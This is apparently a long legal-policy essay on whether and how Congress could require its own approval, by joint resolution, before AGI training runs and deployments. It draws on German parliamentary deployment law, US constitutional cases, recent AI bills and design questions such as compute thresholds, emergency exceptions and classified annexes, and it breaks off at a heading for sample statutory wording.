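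A general authorisation from the Bundestag is not enough for the government to deploy forces. The Bundestag accepted the principle of defending NATO allies when it approved the treaty, but if an ally is attacked, the government still needs a vote on the particular deployment. According to IALANA's *Die Rechtsprechung des BVerfG z ParlBetG* (2015), a summary of the court's rulings by a lawyers' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the same applies to operations under a United Nations resolution.

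The *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the parliamentary participation act, sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the planned duration, and the cost and how the government will pay for it. The Bundestag can accept or refuse the request but cannot amend it. Neither the upper chamber nor the federal president takes part.

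Because each request states a duration, the government must ask for consent again to continue a mission beyond that period. In October 2016 it asked to extend its mission against Islamic State, and the Bundestag agreed by a recorded vote on 10 November, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2017), the parliament's research service. That consent ran until the end of 2017. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent at any time. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution was meant to give Congress this power, but President Trump treated it as void in 2026.

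Minor deployments follow a simplified procedure. The government explains why an operation is minor, and all members of the Bundestag receive the request. Consent then counts as given unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members (32 of the present 630) ask for a debate within seven days. The procedure covers cases such as a scouting party or a few soldiers serving with an ally's forces, but never participation in a war.

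#### Urgent and secret operations

The government may act without prior consent when imminent danger allows no delay, or in a rescue for as long as public debate would endanger the people being rescued. It must still inform the Bundestag "in an appropriate manner" before and during the operation, and must request consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the operation has to end.

The German government has to win a vote to continue the operation, as with a made-affirmative instrument in Britain, but this is a weak protection if the operation is short. In February 2011 two German military aircraft with armed soldiers on board flew 132 people out of Nafurah in Libya. The government never asked for consent, arguing that the flight was not an armed deployment. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that it was an armed deployment, but that the government did not have to seek a vote on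 an operation that was already over and only had to give the Bundestag a prompt and full account.

The ruling is sensible, since a refusal could not have returned anyone to Nafurah. But it means the Bundestag has no vote on an urgent action that the government can finish within hours, such as releasing an AI model's weights.

Longer secret operations usually depend on a public mandate. In November 2001 the Bundestag approved up to 3,900 troops for the American-led campaign against terrorism, including about 100 special forces. The government then kept the special forces' actions in Afghanistan largely secret. Members voted on the size and purpose of the force but not on each raid. This compromise is workable if the mandate is narrow, but members can hardly judge when to withdraw consent if they do not know what the soldiers are doing.

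#### Which actions need consent

The act covers operations in which soldiers are involved in armed action or can expect to be. It does not cover planning and preparation, nor humanitarian aid if the soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and nobody expects fighting. The government's explanatory memorandum, *Begründung Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, exempts soldiers at permanent NATO headquarters but not those at a headquarters NATO has set up for a particular armed operation.

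A 2016 bill would have changed some of these definitions, partly to make Germany a more dependable ally. In *Stellungnahme zur Vorbereitung der Sachverständigenanhörung*, Sauer (2016) told a Bundestag committee that parts of the bill made the consent requirement narrower than the Constitutional Court demanded. The bill did not become law. A statute on AGI would raise the same problem. If it exempted "preparation", officials could argue that a training run merely prepares for deployment.

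### Party control and the default

The Bundestag appears never to have refused a government's request to deploy troops. It probably came closest in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder doubted that his own coalition would supply a majority and combined the question with a vote of confidence. Coalition members who opposed the deployment had to choose between approving it and bringing down their own government. Schröder won by 336 votes to 326. An American president cannot do this, because losing such a vote in Congress would not remove him from office.

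The British and German records are a poor guide to how often Congress would use a lawful one-chamber veto, and the Australian Senate's record is a better one. Congress rejected about a fifth of the reorganisation plans that presidents after Hoover sent it, while the British Parliament rejected about one instrument in 10,000. This comparison exaggerates the difference because most British instruments are routine, but American presidents also often face a chamber that the other party controls.

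Requiring parliamentary approval instead of allowing annulment still matters when the government has a majority. In the House of Commons, ministers can defeat an annulment motion by never scheduling it, but they have to bring an affirmative instrument to a vote. The German government has to say in public how many troops it wants to deploy and for how long, and defend the deployment again if it wants to extend it. It may drop or shrink some missions to keep its coalition together, though such cases are hard to count.

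Germany's simplified procedure also addresses the workload objection to the REINS Act by reserving full votes for disputed cases. Congress probably could not copy it directly, because under *Chadha* five per cent of the House could not suspend an executive decision by objecting to it. Congress could instead require a joint resolution of approval for every covered decision and let each chamber pass undisputed resolutions without debate.

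## Whether Congress may require its approval for AGI training and deployment

Suppose Congress banned AGI training runs and deployments unless it approved each one by joint resolution. Every approval would pass both chambers and go to the president, so the statute would satisfy bicameralism and presentment. The statute could still be invalid if Congress had no power over the activity, or if the statute took away a power that the Constitution gives the president alone. No court has ruled on a statute of this kind.

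### A national project and private companies

Congress has several sources of power over a national AGI project. It controls federal spending, creates the agencies that would run the project, and makes rules for federal property, which would include a model the government owned. If the project were military, Congress could also use its powers to raise armies and to make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". According to Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026), the framers limited army funding to two years so that every new Congress would keep some influence over the armed forces.

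Congress has already used these powers in a small way. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and AGI, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

To regulate private companies, Congress would rely on its power over interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. A large training run has a much clearer connection to commerce, since it uses a great deal of purchased equipment to make something for sale nationwide.

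Congress has also banned private work on a dangerous technology before. In 1946 it made the production of nuclear material a government monopoly, and in 1954 it passed another law that let companies build reactors under licence. But Congress left each licence to an agency, so this precedent supports the ban better than it supports a congressional vote on each project.

A company might object that the ban violates its freedom of speech, since some courts have treated computer code as speech. This objection is stronger against a ban on publishing a model's weights than against a ban on training the model.

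Congress would also have to deal with powers that the executive already claims under older statutes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which forced the AI company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, objects that the administration did this without explicit authority from Congress. The Center wants any restriction on a model to be open to judicial review and perhaps to a congressional override. Under *Chadha*, Congress would have to pass a law to override a restriction.

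The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, raises a similar problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the act does not let the president decide which models companies may release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that he might use it to make companies accept contracts for a single government-run project. Both could be right, because the power to place orders is different from the power to license products. To prevent a president from relying on the act, Congress would have to state that its ban applies despite any earlier law.

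### The argument for a binding requirement

The case for the statute has four premises:

1. Congress may forbid the training run or deployment.
2. Congress may lift the ban for a particular run or deployment by passing a later law.
3. If Congress declines to pass that law, it has not exercised a legislative veto.
4. The ban does not take away a power that belongs exclusively to the president.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban the government's own use of AI by default in sensitive areas that Congress chooses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Congress would then approve particular systems by ordinary law. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular troops from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress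 expressly authorises it.

*Bowsher v. Synar* lets Congress control the executive by passing new laws, and each approval would be a new law. Congress could cite this if a president objected that choosing the safeguards and users for each model amounted to running the project itself. Congress has also long passed detailed laws about single projects. O'Keefe points out that early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations.

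A private company might object that Congress was singling it out in violation of the Constitution, which forbids laws that punish named people without a trial. If Congress refused to lift a ban that covered every developer, the company would be no worse off than its competitors. The objection would be more serious if Congress wrote the ban against one company, or approved every application except one because it believed that company had broken the law. The second case resembles what troubled Justice Powell in *Chadha*.

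The claim that a chamber's refusal to approve an action is not a legislative veto came up in the dispute over the REINS Act. It is easier to defend for a statute requiring Congress to approve AGI training and deployment, because that statute would not give officials any power that a chamber could then block. A president could answer that the Constitution already gives him that power, so the statute's validity depends mainly on whether he is right.

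### Youngstown and Zivotofsky

A president who started a training run that Congress had banned would be in the weakest position under Justice Jackson's test in *Youngstown*. He would win only if the Constitution gave him a power over the run that Congress could not limit.

*Youngstown* is a good precedent for Congress. President Truman lost even though he argued that American forces in Korea needed the steel. Jackson accepted that Congress could not take command of the forces away from the president, but wrote that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". A model that nobody has trained yet is more like Truman's steel than a regiment, because the president wants it for the forces he commands but it is not yet part of them.

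The Court had also enforced a limit on a president's military orders in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from them as well. The Court made a captain who followed those orders pay damages.

*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) is the best recent precedent for a president who defies a statute. In 2002 Congress ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it. The department refused because presidents had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. Justice Jackson had considered presidential power weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress, but the Court still ruled for the president, 6–3. It held that he alone may recognise foreign states, and that Congress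 could not make him contradict his own position in a passport.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court's reasoning in that case could arguably help the executive in later disputes over foreign affairs. It probably would not help much in a dispute over a training run, because the Constitution gives Congress several express powers over armies, money and commerce, but none to recognise states. The Court also declined to accept the government's broader claim to exclusive power over foreign relations. *Zivotofsky* would matter more if Congress required the president to get its approval before discussing AGI with China.

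### Military command and secrets

Lawyers disagree about how much of the president's military authority Congress can regulate. In *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*, Mansour (2026) argues that Congress may enact rules of engagement, which govern when and how troops use force. But she thinks the Constitution leaves the president a core of battlefield command that Congress cannot restrict by statute. She also stresses that presidents interpret the Constitution for themselves, and that their broad readings have usually prevailed in practice.

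Others take more extreme positions on both sides. Mansour cites the law professor Jules Lobel, who thinks Congress can override every commander-in-chief power except command itself. A 2002 Justice Department memo on interrogation claimed that Congress could not set the terms on which a president conducts wartime operations. The department later withdrew the memo, but Mansour considers its arguments still open to debate.

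President Trump has taken a broad view of his military powers. When he signed the annual defence law in 2025, he objected in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) to clauses restricting his control of the "personnel and materiel" he thought necessary for military missions. He also said he would notify Congress before certain military actions only where this was feasible and consistent with his powers. A president could call an AGI model materiel and treat an approval requirement the same way.

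But the administration does not claim that every limit on military AI is unconstitutional. In July 2026 the House was considering a defence bill that would have required a new policy on autonomous weapons, including measures of human involvement. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) opposed this requirement as imprecise and bureaucratic, but raised no constitutional objection to it. The same statement said that a 60-day wait before changes to regional military commands infringed the president's role as commander in chief. This suggests that even this administration sees rules for weapons as less threatening than rules for the command of forces, though such statements are too brief to establish this.

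Presidents also claim control over national security secrets, as the White House (2025) did when it opposed part of another defence bill. The Supreme Court gave this claim some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) by tracing the president's authority over classified information to the Constitution. Yet the Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and Congress has legislated on nuclear secrets since 1946.

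The approval requirement mostly avoids this dispute because it does not order the president to disclose anything. He could keep the details of a model secret, but the ban would then stay in place unless Congress was willing to approve a model it knew little about. Congress can also vote on measures whose details are classified. Its annual intelligence bills refer to a classified schedule of spending, which members can read in a secure room.

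### A training run

Congress has the strongest case for requiring its approval before a training run. The run needs money, staff and computers, all of which Congress may provide or withhold, and it happens before anyone can use the model in battle. The president could argue that a rival was close to AGI and that waiting would be too dangerous. Truman made a similar argument for seizing the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court rejected it in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952).

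A court would probably uphold the requirement even if the project belonged to the armed forces. The president's best argument against it would be that further training is part of operating a weapon already in use, as when a military model needs an update to recognise a new kind of missile. Congress could avoid most such disputes by requiring approval only for training runs above a certain size.

### Research inside the project

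The project's staff might first use a finished model to do AI research, including designing its successor. The president could not easily call this a military operation, but he could claim a right to manage the executive branch and choose the tools his officials use. A lecture published by LawAI argues that AI could expand presidential control of government without going beyond current constitutional doctrine. On that view, a president who gave a department's work to a model would be managing the executive branch in a new way.

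This argument shows that a president may do so when Congress is silent, not that Congress cannot stop him. Congress decides which agencies exist, how many people they may hire and what equipment they may buy. O'Keefe adds that the Constitution already requires the Senate to consent to the president's most senior appointments. He argues that if one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who heads the department. The comparison makes an approval requirement look reasonable, but it is not direct legal support because the appointments clause covers people.

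Defining deployment could be a bigger problem than meeting constitutional requirements. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress, because otherwise they could not work out what to propose. If a statute on AGI copied this exemption, officials could run thousands of copies of a model on AI research and call it all development. He acknowledges that Congress would need to define deployment carefully. For AGI, the definition would have to distinguish experiments on the model from work the model does.

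### Use as a weapon

Congress can decide whether the armed forces have a weapon, as it did in 1984 with binary chemical weapons and the MX missile. It can probably also forbid certain uses of a weapon. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

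The president's claim becomes much stronger once Congress has approved a weapon and the country is at war. William Howard Taft, a former president who later became Chief Justice, wrote in 1916 that Congress could not order the army to follow a particular battle plan. If Congress had approved a model for attacking enemy computer networks, it probably could not require another vote before each attack. A law that approved a category of use in advance, with limits on targets and on what the model could do without a human decision, would more likely be constitutional.

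An AGI model might also plan a whole campaign, which makes it harder to classify. A president could argue that choosing the model is like choosing a general to command an operation. Congress could reply that the Senate confirms generals, and that it was deciding whether the military could use the model at all, not which battles to use it in. A court might accept either argument.

One policy objection is weaker. An essay in Lawfare argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, but that presidents need the freedom to drop a supplier whose system is unreliable or biased. An approval requirement would leave them that freedom, because officials would need permission to start using a model but not to stop.

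### Use during an attack

The statute would be most vulnerable if a president used an unapproved model to defend the country during an attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court said a president must resist an invasion without waiting for Congress. Modern executive branch lawyers concede that Congress may be able to restrict a president's power to use force, but Anderson notes that they have sometimes suggested an exception for national self-defence.

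The power to resist an attack does not necessarily include the power to use any means. Congress bans some methods even in wartime, as in the War Crimes Act. But if an enemy's AI were shutting down the electricity grid and the project's model were the only system fast enough to stop it, a judge would be very unlikely to order the president to switch the model off, and might well hold that the ban on using it could not apply.

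Congress could remove this objection by exempting the immediate defence against an attack already under way. It would lose little, since few presidents would obey the ban then. But the exemption should depend on an actual attack, because Secretary Pompeo's use of the arms sales law in 2019 showed how loosely an official can interpret the word "emergency". The president's claim would also weaken as the danger passed and Congress had time to vote.

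### Who could sue

A valid requirement would restrain a determined president only if somebody could enforce it, and individual members of Congress almost certainly could not. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members lacked standing to challenge a law they said reduced the value of their votes, and noted that neither chamber had authorised the suit.

A whole chamber has a better chance of being allowed to sue than individual members do. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House sue over money that President Trump had diverted to a border wall, though the Supreme Court vacated the decision after the dispute ended. The House could argue that an unapproved training run similarly deprived it of a vote. If 218 representatives had voted against approval, they could also authorise a lawsuit, but there might be no majority for suing if House leaders had never scheduled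 a vote.

Private plaintiffs would need a specific injury. A citizen's fear of AGI would not qualify, because the public at large would share it, and under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) Congress cannot solve this by giving everybody a right to sue. A company that had obeyed the ban while a competitor broke it might have standing, if Congress let it sue the competitor. Such suits could be important for private training runs, because a president who favoured a company might decline to prosecute it.

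Judges are often reluctant to decide security cases, but a clear statute would make them less so. In an earlier round of the passport dispute, *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether a statute was constitutional even though it concerned foreign policy. Judges may still disagree about how far to defer to the executive. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over military use of the company's models. Two weeks later an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request to suspend the department's action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A training run might finish before courts ruled on such requests.

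### Breaches that nobody sees

People can't sue over a secret training run if they don't know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Months later Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked a secret order for telephone records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that customers of the company named in the order could sue and that the collection was unlawful.

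AI could make such leaks rarer. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that government AI systems would by default keep secrets and obey orders, so officials might give them the most controversial work. It asks whether engineers could build these systems to report automatically to congressional committees. Such reporting might work for ordinary operations, but the officials it was meant to expose could have it removed.

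A very large training run would be harder to hide than the use of a finished model, because it needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and many contractors. A few officials could start using a model for secret research without buying anything new. Congress would therefore probably need its own inspectors inside the project, with access to records of what the project's computers were doing.

### Penalties for officials and contractors

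O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on federal employees who wilfully deployed AI without approval, and on suppliers who wilfully helped them. He models these on the Antideficiency Act, under which no one has been prosecuted. The Justice Department would decide whether to charge anyone, and its lawyers might already have advised that the deployment was legal. The president could also pardon those involved. Under *Trump v. United States* (2024), he would be immune for acts within his core constitutional powers, and at least presumptively immune for other official acts.

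The threat could still deter people below him. They could not be certain of a pardon, and a later administration could bring charges if the statute of limitations had not expired. An engineer or budget officer with little to gain from the run might refuse to take that risk, though the threat would weaken if AI systems replaced those employees.

Contractors may be easier to deter than officials because a company has money to lose, answers to shareholders and will have to deal with Congress for years. The statute could deny payment for unapproved work and bar the company from federal contracts for several years. Congress could also let an employee who exposed the work sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, as the False Claims Act allows for fraud. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss such a suit, but it would have to do so publicly.

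## Designs for a binding congressional vote on AGI training and deployment

Members of Congress have proposed many ways to regulate advanced AI, but nearly all leave decisions about particular models to officials. Two bills from 2025 come closer to a binding vote because each makes some executive action depend on a joint resolution of approval.

### Two bills with an approval requirement

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create an Energy Department programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

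The approval requirement applies only to the definition of covered systems. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would have no effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Congress would not vote on individual models, and the department could not reject them, so a developer that took part in the tests could release a model that did badly.

S. 2938 would also leave out much of a national AGI project. It defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a project could use a model for its own research without deploying it. Its duties apply to a "person" who builds systems for commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government. Yet the bill anticipates a larger government role, since it would require the department to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including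 potential nationalization", if such a system seemed likely to arise.

H.R. 5022, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, would have Congress vote on individual shipments of advanced AI chips to China. According to a summary on congress.wiki, a shipment could go ahead only if the Commerce Department approved it after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution for it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, would let an export go ahead unless Congress objected. H.R. 5022 exempts only humanitarian uses, American embassies and consulates, and chips returned after repair. It would probably work as a ban, because Congress is unlikely to find time to vote on a steady stream of shipments.

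Both bills contain expiry dates that favour the executive. H.R. 5022, including its requirement for a vote, would expire after three years. The testing programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date strengthens Congress when it applies to a power given to the executive, but these dates apply to restrictions, so opponents would only have to block renewal.

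*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would impose a ban that only a later law could lift. The moratorium would last "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This wording could cause disputes over which law is good enough, since a developer could argue that a weak one had ended the moratorium. A statute on AGI could avoid this problem by prescribing the text of the resolution that lifts the ban.

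### Who could block a model under the 2026 proposals

Most of the later proposals give the power to block a model to a department or regulator:

| Proposal | Who could block a model | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security Department, by ordering a shutdown | No vote on individual models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A new AI department | Bans superintelligence in the statute itself; no vote on other models |
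| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No vote on individual models |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | No vote on individual models |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | No vote on individual models |
| Dario Amodei's plan, November | The government | No vote on individual models |

The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The source for the shutdown power is Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

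A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that after the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. But according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would end once a new agency was running and had set its rules, so Congress would not have to vote again.

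*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It began in July as a bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

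Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but would let the government block risky training, and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked a month earlier, was much weaker. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

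A regulator has advantages in overseeing private companies, since it can employ specialists, apply the same tests to every developer and act when Congress is away. But a Commerce Secretary who can block a company's model is a poor check on a national AGI project, because the Secretary and the project's head answer to the same president. If the president wants the training run, the Secretary will probably approve it or be fired. The case for a vote in Congress is therefore strongest where the government is the developer.

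### One training run under five designs

In three hypothetical cases, the president wants a national AGI project to start a large training run, and every member of Congress votes. In the first, the House opposes the run by 225 to 210 and the Senate opposes it by 53 to 47. In the second, the House vote is the same, but the Senate supports the run by 53 to 47. In the third, both chambers support it by those margins. The table assumes that fast-track rules force a vote in each chamber and prevent a filibuster.

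| Design | Both chambers opposed | House opposed, Senate in favour | Both in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-house or committee veto | Run goes ahead, because the veto has no legal force | Run goes ahead | Run goes ahead |
| Waiting period with a joint resolution of disapproval | Run goes ahead after the president's veto | Run goes ahead | Run goes ahead |
| Ban lifted only by a joint resolution of approval | No run | No run | Run goes ahead |
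| Money withheld until a joint resolution of approval | No publicly funded run | No publicly funded run | Run goes ahead |
| Authority that expires unless renewed | Run goes ahead until the authority expires | Run goes ahead until the authority expires | Run goes ahead, and Congress renews the authority |

The waiting period produces the same result in all three cases. When both chambers are opposed, the president vetoes their resolution, and the opponents need 65 more representatives and 14 more senators to override the veto.

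Under an approval requirement, the president must persuade Congress. If both chambers are opposed, he must win over eight representatives and three senators, with the vice president breaking the tie in the Senate. If only the House is opposed, the eight representatives are enough. He might get them by accepting a smaller run or stricter safeguards. The requirement produces the same results as a one-house veto would if it were valid, but Congress must also vote on runs it supports.

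The number of votes needed for approval depends on the fast track. Without one, the 47 senators who oppose the run in the last case could filibuster the approval, and the Speaker could refuse to schedule it in the House. Some members might prefer to keep the filibuster. If Congress limited debate in the House but not in the Senate, approval would in practice take 60 senators, so a president would usually need votes from both parties. But 41 senators could then stop a run that large majorities wanted.

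Withholding money works as well as a ban only while the project depends on new appropriations. Congress could use both, so that the project's officials would have to get around both to proceed.

Expiring authority lets Congress judge a project's record instead of each proposal. A project that made twelve large training runs under one-year authority would need one renewal instead of twelve approvals. If a six-month run began with four months of authority left, the project would have to stop it two-thirds of the way through unless both chambers renewed the authority. A three-month run would finish before the authority expired, so Congress could not stop it by declining to renew. Expiry is therefore a useful limit on the project as a whole but a weak one on any single run. It also works only if the statute forbids the activity once the authority ends.

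### What counts as one decision

AI development is more continuous than a missile purchase, which has a contract and a date. Developers train a base model, train it further on particular tasks, release it, update it and reuse parts of it in the next model. If the statute required a vote on each training run, officials could argue that a new stage was only an update to a run Congress had already approved. Requiring a vote on every update instead would mean weekly votes in Congress.

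It would be better for Congress to approve a set of limits. The project would tell Congress how much computation it wanted to use, where, until what date and for what purpose. It could then train and adjust the model within those limits, but would need another vote before exceeding any of them. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let the government impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into a model's development.

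Using a finished model inside the project needs its own vote, since the model could help design its successor before anyone outside had access to it. The statute could define deployment as any use other than testing, and require separate approvals before training, before deployment inside the project, and before anyone outside receives access. Publishing the weights should need express approval even if Congress has allowed other outside access, because no later vote can recall the copies.

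If the national project trained two such models a year, Congress would hold six votes. If five companies also did so, the total would be 36, and members would probably stop reading the files. Congress could hold fewer votes by setting two thresholds. A regulator would license models above the lower threshold, as the MONITOR Act proposes, and Congress would vote only on models above the higher one and on the national project.

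### Thresholds and how to evade them

The amount of computation is a convenient trigger for a vote because officials can calculate it before training starts and auditors can check it against the computers' records. But a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing the work. If the threshold were 10²⁸ operations, a developer could use 8 × 10²⁷ to train a base model and another 4 × 10²⁷ to improve it later. Neither stage would reach the threshold, though the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁸. The statute should therefore count all the computation used to make a model, including what was used to train any earlier model whose weights it reuses.

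The total should also include earlier models whose output the developer produced to train the new one. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model under one approval and use it to teach a smaller model that needed none. The rule has to be limited to output made for that purpose, because ordinary internet text now contains a lot of AI writing.

Better methods weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, then after two years they could match a model trained with 10²⁸ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁷, without a vote. S. 2938 handles this badly because it requires Congress to approve any new definition, so if Congress does nothing, the old one stays in place even when it has become far too loose.

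Congress could let a regulator lower the threshold by an ordinary rule, down to a minimum stated in the statute, but require a new law to raise it. The regulator could then keep up with better methods, while the executive could not exempt its own project by raising the threshold. Companies would object that a lower threshold exposed them to new burdens without a vote in Congress. The minimum would limit those burdens, and companies could still challenge the rule in court.

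A capability test would be closer to what Congress cares about. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the test would be of little use in deciding whether to allow training. The definition is also loose enough that some readings of it cover models already in public use.

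Someone must also decide whether a model meets the capability test. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an official whom Congress controls could not make a finding with legal effect. The president's officials could, but they might decline to make an inconvenient one. The amount of computation should therefore be the main trigger. A capability test can supplement it by requiring a pause and a new vote if a model is much more capable than the project told Congress to expect.

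### Voting in time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that government moves slowly compared with AI, and likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. By September 2026 he thought the problem had become worse, because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

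A deadline counted in days of session can fall months after a decision is submitted. In mid-September the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If a statute had given the House twenty days of session to vote on a training run submitted that week, the deadline would probably have fallen in December.

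The best way to count days depends on the design. A waiting period should exclude long recesses, since otherwise the run could begin before members returned. An approval requirement blocks the run until Congress approves it, so its deadlines protect the project from neglect and should be set in calendar days. For example, committees could have ten days to report, with votes due by day 15 in the first chamber and day 20 in the second. If Congress were away, the president could use his constitutional power to call it back on "extraordinary Occasions".

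Twenty days is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would have developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Congress could vote during that wait without adding delay. It could also vote on a training run while contractors were still installing the computers. The project would lose time only if it asked for approval late or if Congress refused.

No statute can guarantee that Congress will vote by a deadline, because either chamber can suspend its own rules. If the law requires approval, a missed vote blocks the training run. Approvals should also lapse if the project does not begin within, say, six months. Otherwise, officials could collect approvals from a friendly Congress and use them after an election, when both the technology and the members of Congress had changed.

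### Classified details and public votes

The executive would want to keep much of a request secret, including the location of the computers, the training methods and the security weaknesses that testers had found. Even so, both full chambers have to vote. A statute could not let party leaders or the intelligence committees approve runs in private instead, because making their consent legally necessary would create a committee veto, which *Chadha* forbids.

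The resolution can be public while the details stay in a classified annex. The public text would identify the request by number and state the limit on computation, the permitted uses and the expiry date. As with the annual intelligence bills, every member could read the annex in a secure room, with help from staff who had security clearance and understood the subject. The chambers could debate in closed session and then vote in public.

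Representative Lori Trahan made a related argument for her FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call, she wanted responsibility for AI safety to be "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security apparatus. A public resolution would also let engineers and contractors know what the law allowed, whereas it would be hard to blame them for exceeding a secret limit.

A public request would reveal to rival countries that the project was ready for a larger run and roughly how large it would be. They might learn some of this anyway from satellite pictures, chip purchases and electricity use, but probably not the date. The project could reduce the risk by requesting approval for a broad range of computation well in advance, but members would then know less about the particular run they were approving.

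Secrecy also lets the executive change a plan after the vote. The statute should limit an approval to what the submission and its annex disclose, and void it if officials knowingly concealed an important test result. This would give the project's staff a reason to include bad news.

### Emergencies and invalid clauses

An emergency exception should cover only an attack already under way. It should let the president use an existing model for defence, but not publish weights or start a training run, which would take months.

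The exception could last 21 days, one day longer than the fast track for approval, so that a president who needed more time could get it from Congress before the exception expired. He should not be able to renew it himself, because officials could then extend it indefinitely. Nor should he be able to declare a new emergency for each stage of a long cyberattack. A limit of one use a year would prevent this. If a second serious attack came within the year, he might defy the limit, and a court would probably not stop him. But he would have to defend that choice openly, without claiming that Congress had already authorised it.

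The statute should also state what happens if a court strikes down part of it. If the court strikes down the special approval procedure, the ban should remain, and Congress could still lift it by passing an ordinary law. If the court strikes down the ban on government projects, a separate spending condition should take effect.

An inseverability clause would not help until a court ruled, so Congress could also release the project's money each month only after the project's head certified, under penalty of perjury, that the project had obeyed the statute. A head who believed the ban was unconstitutional and ignored it would have to lie or go without the money. Congress and the courts could act on a false or missing certification more easily than on a secret legal opinion.

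### Sample wording

The main provisions could read as follows. The figures are placeholders.

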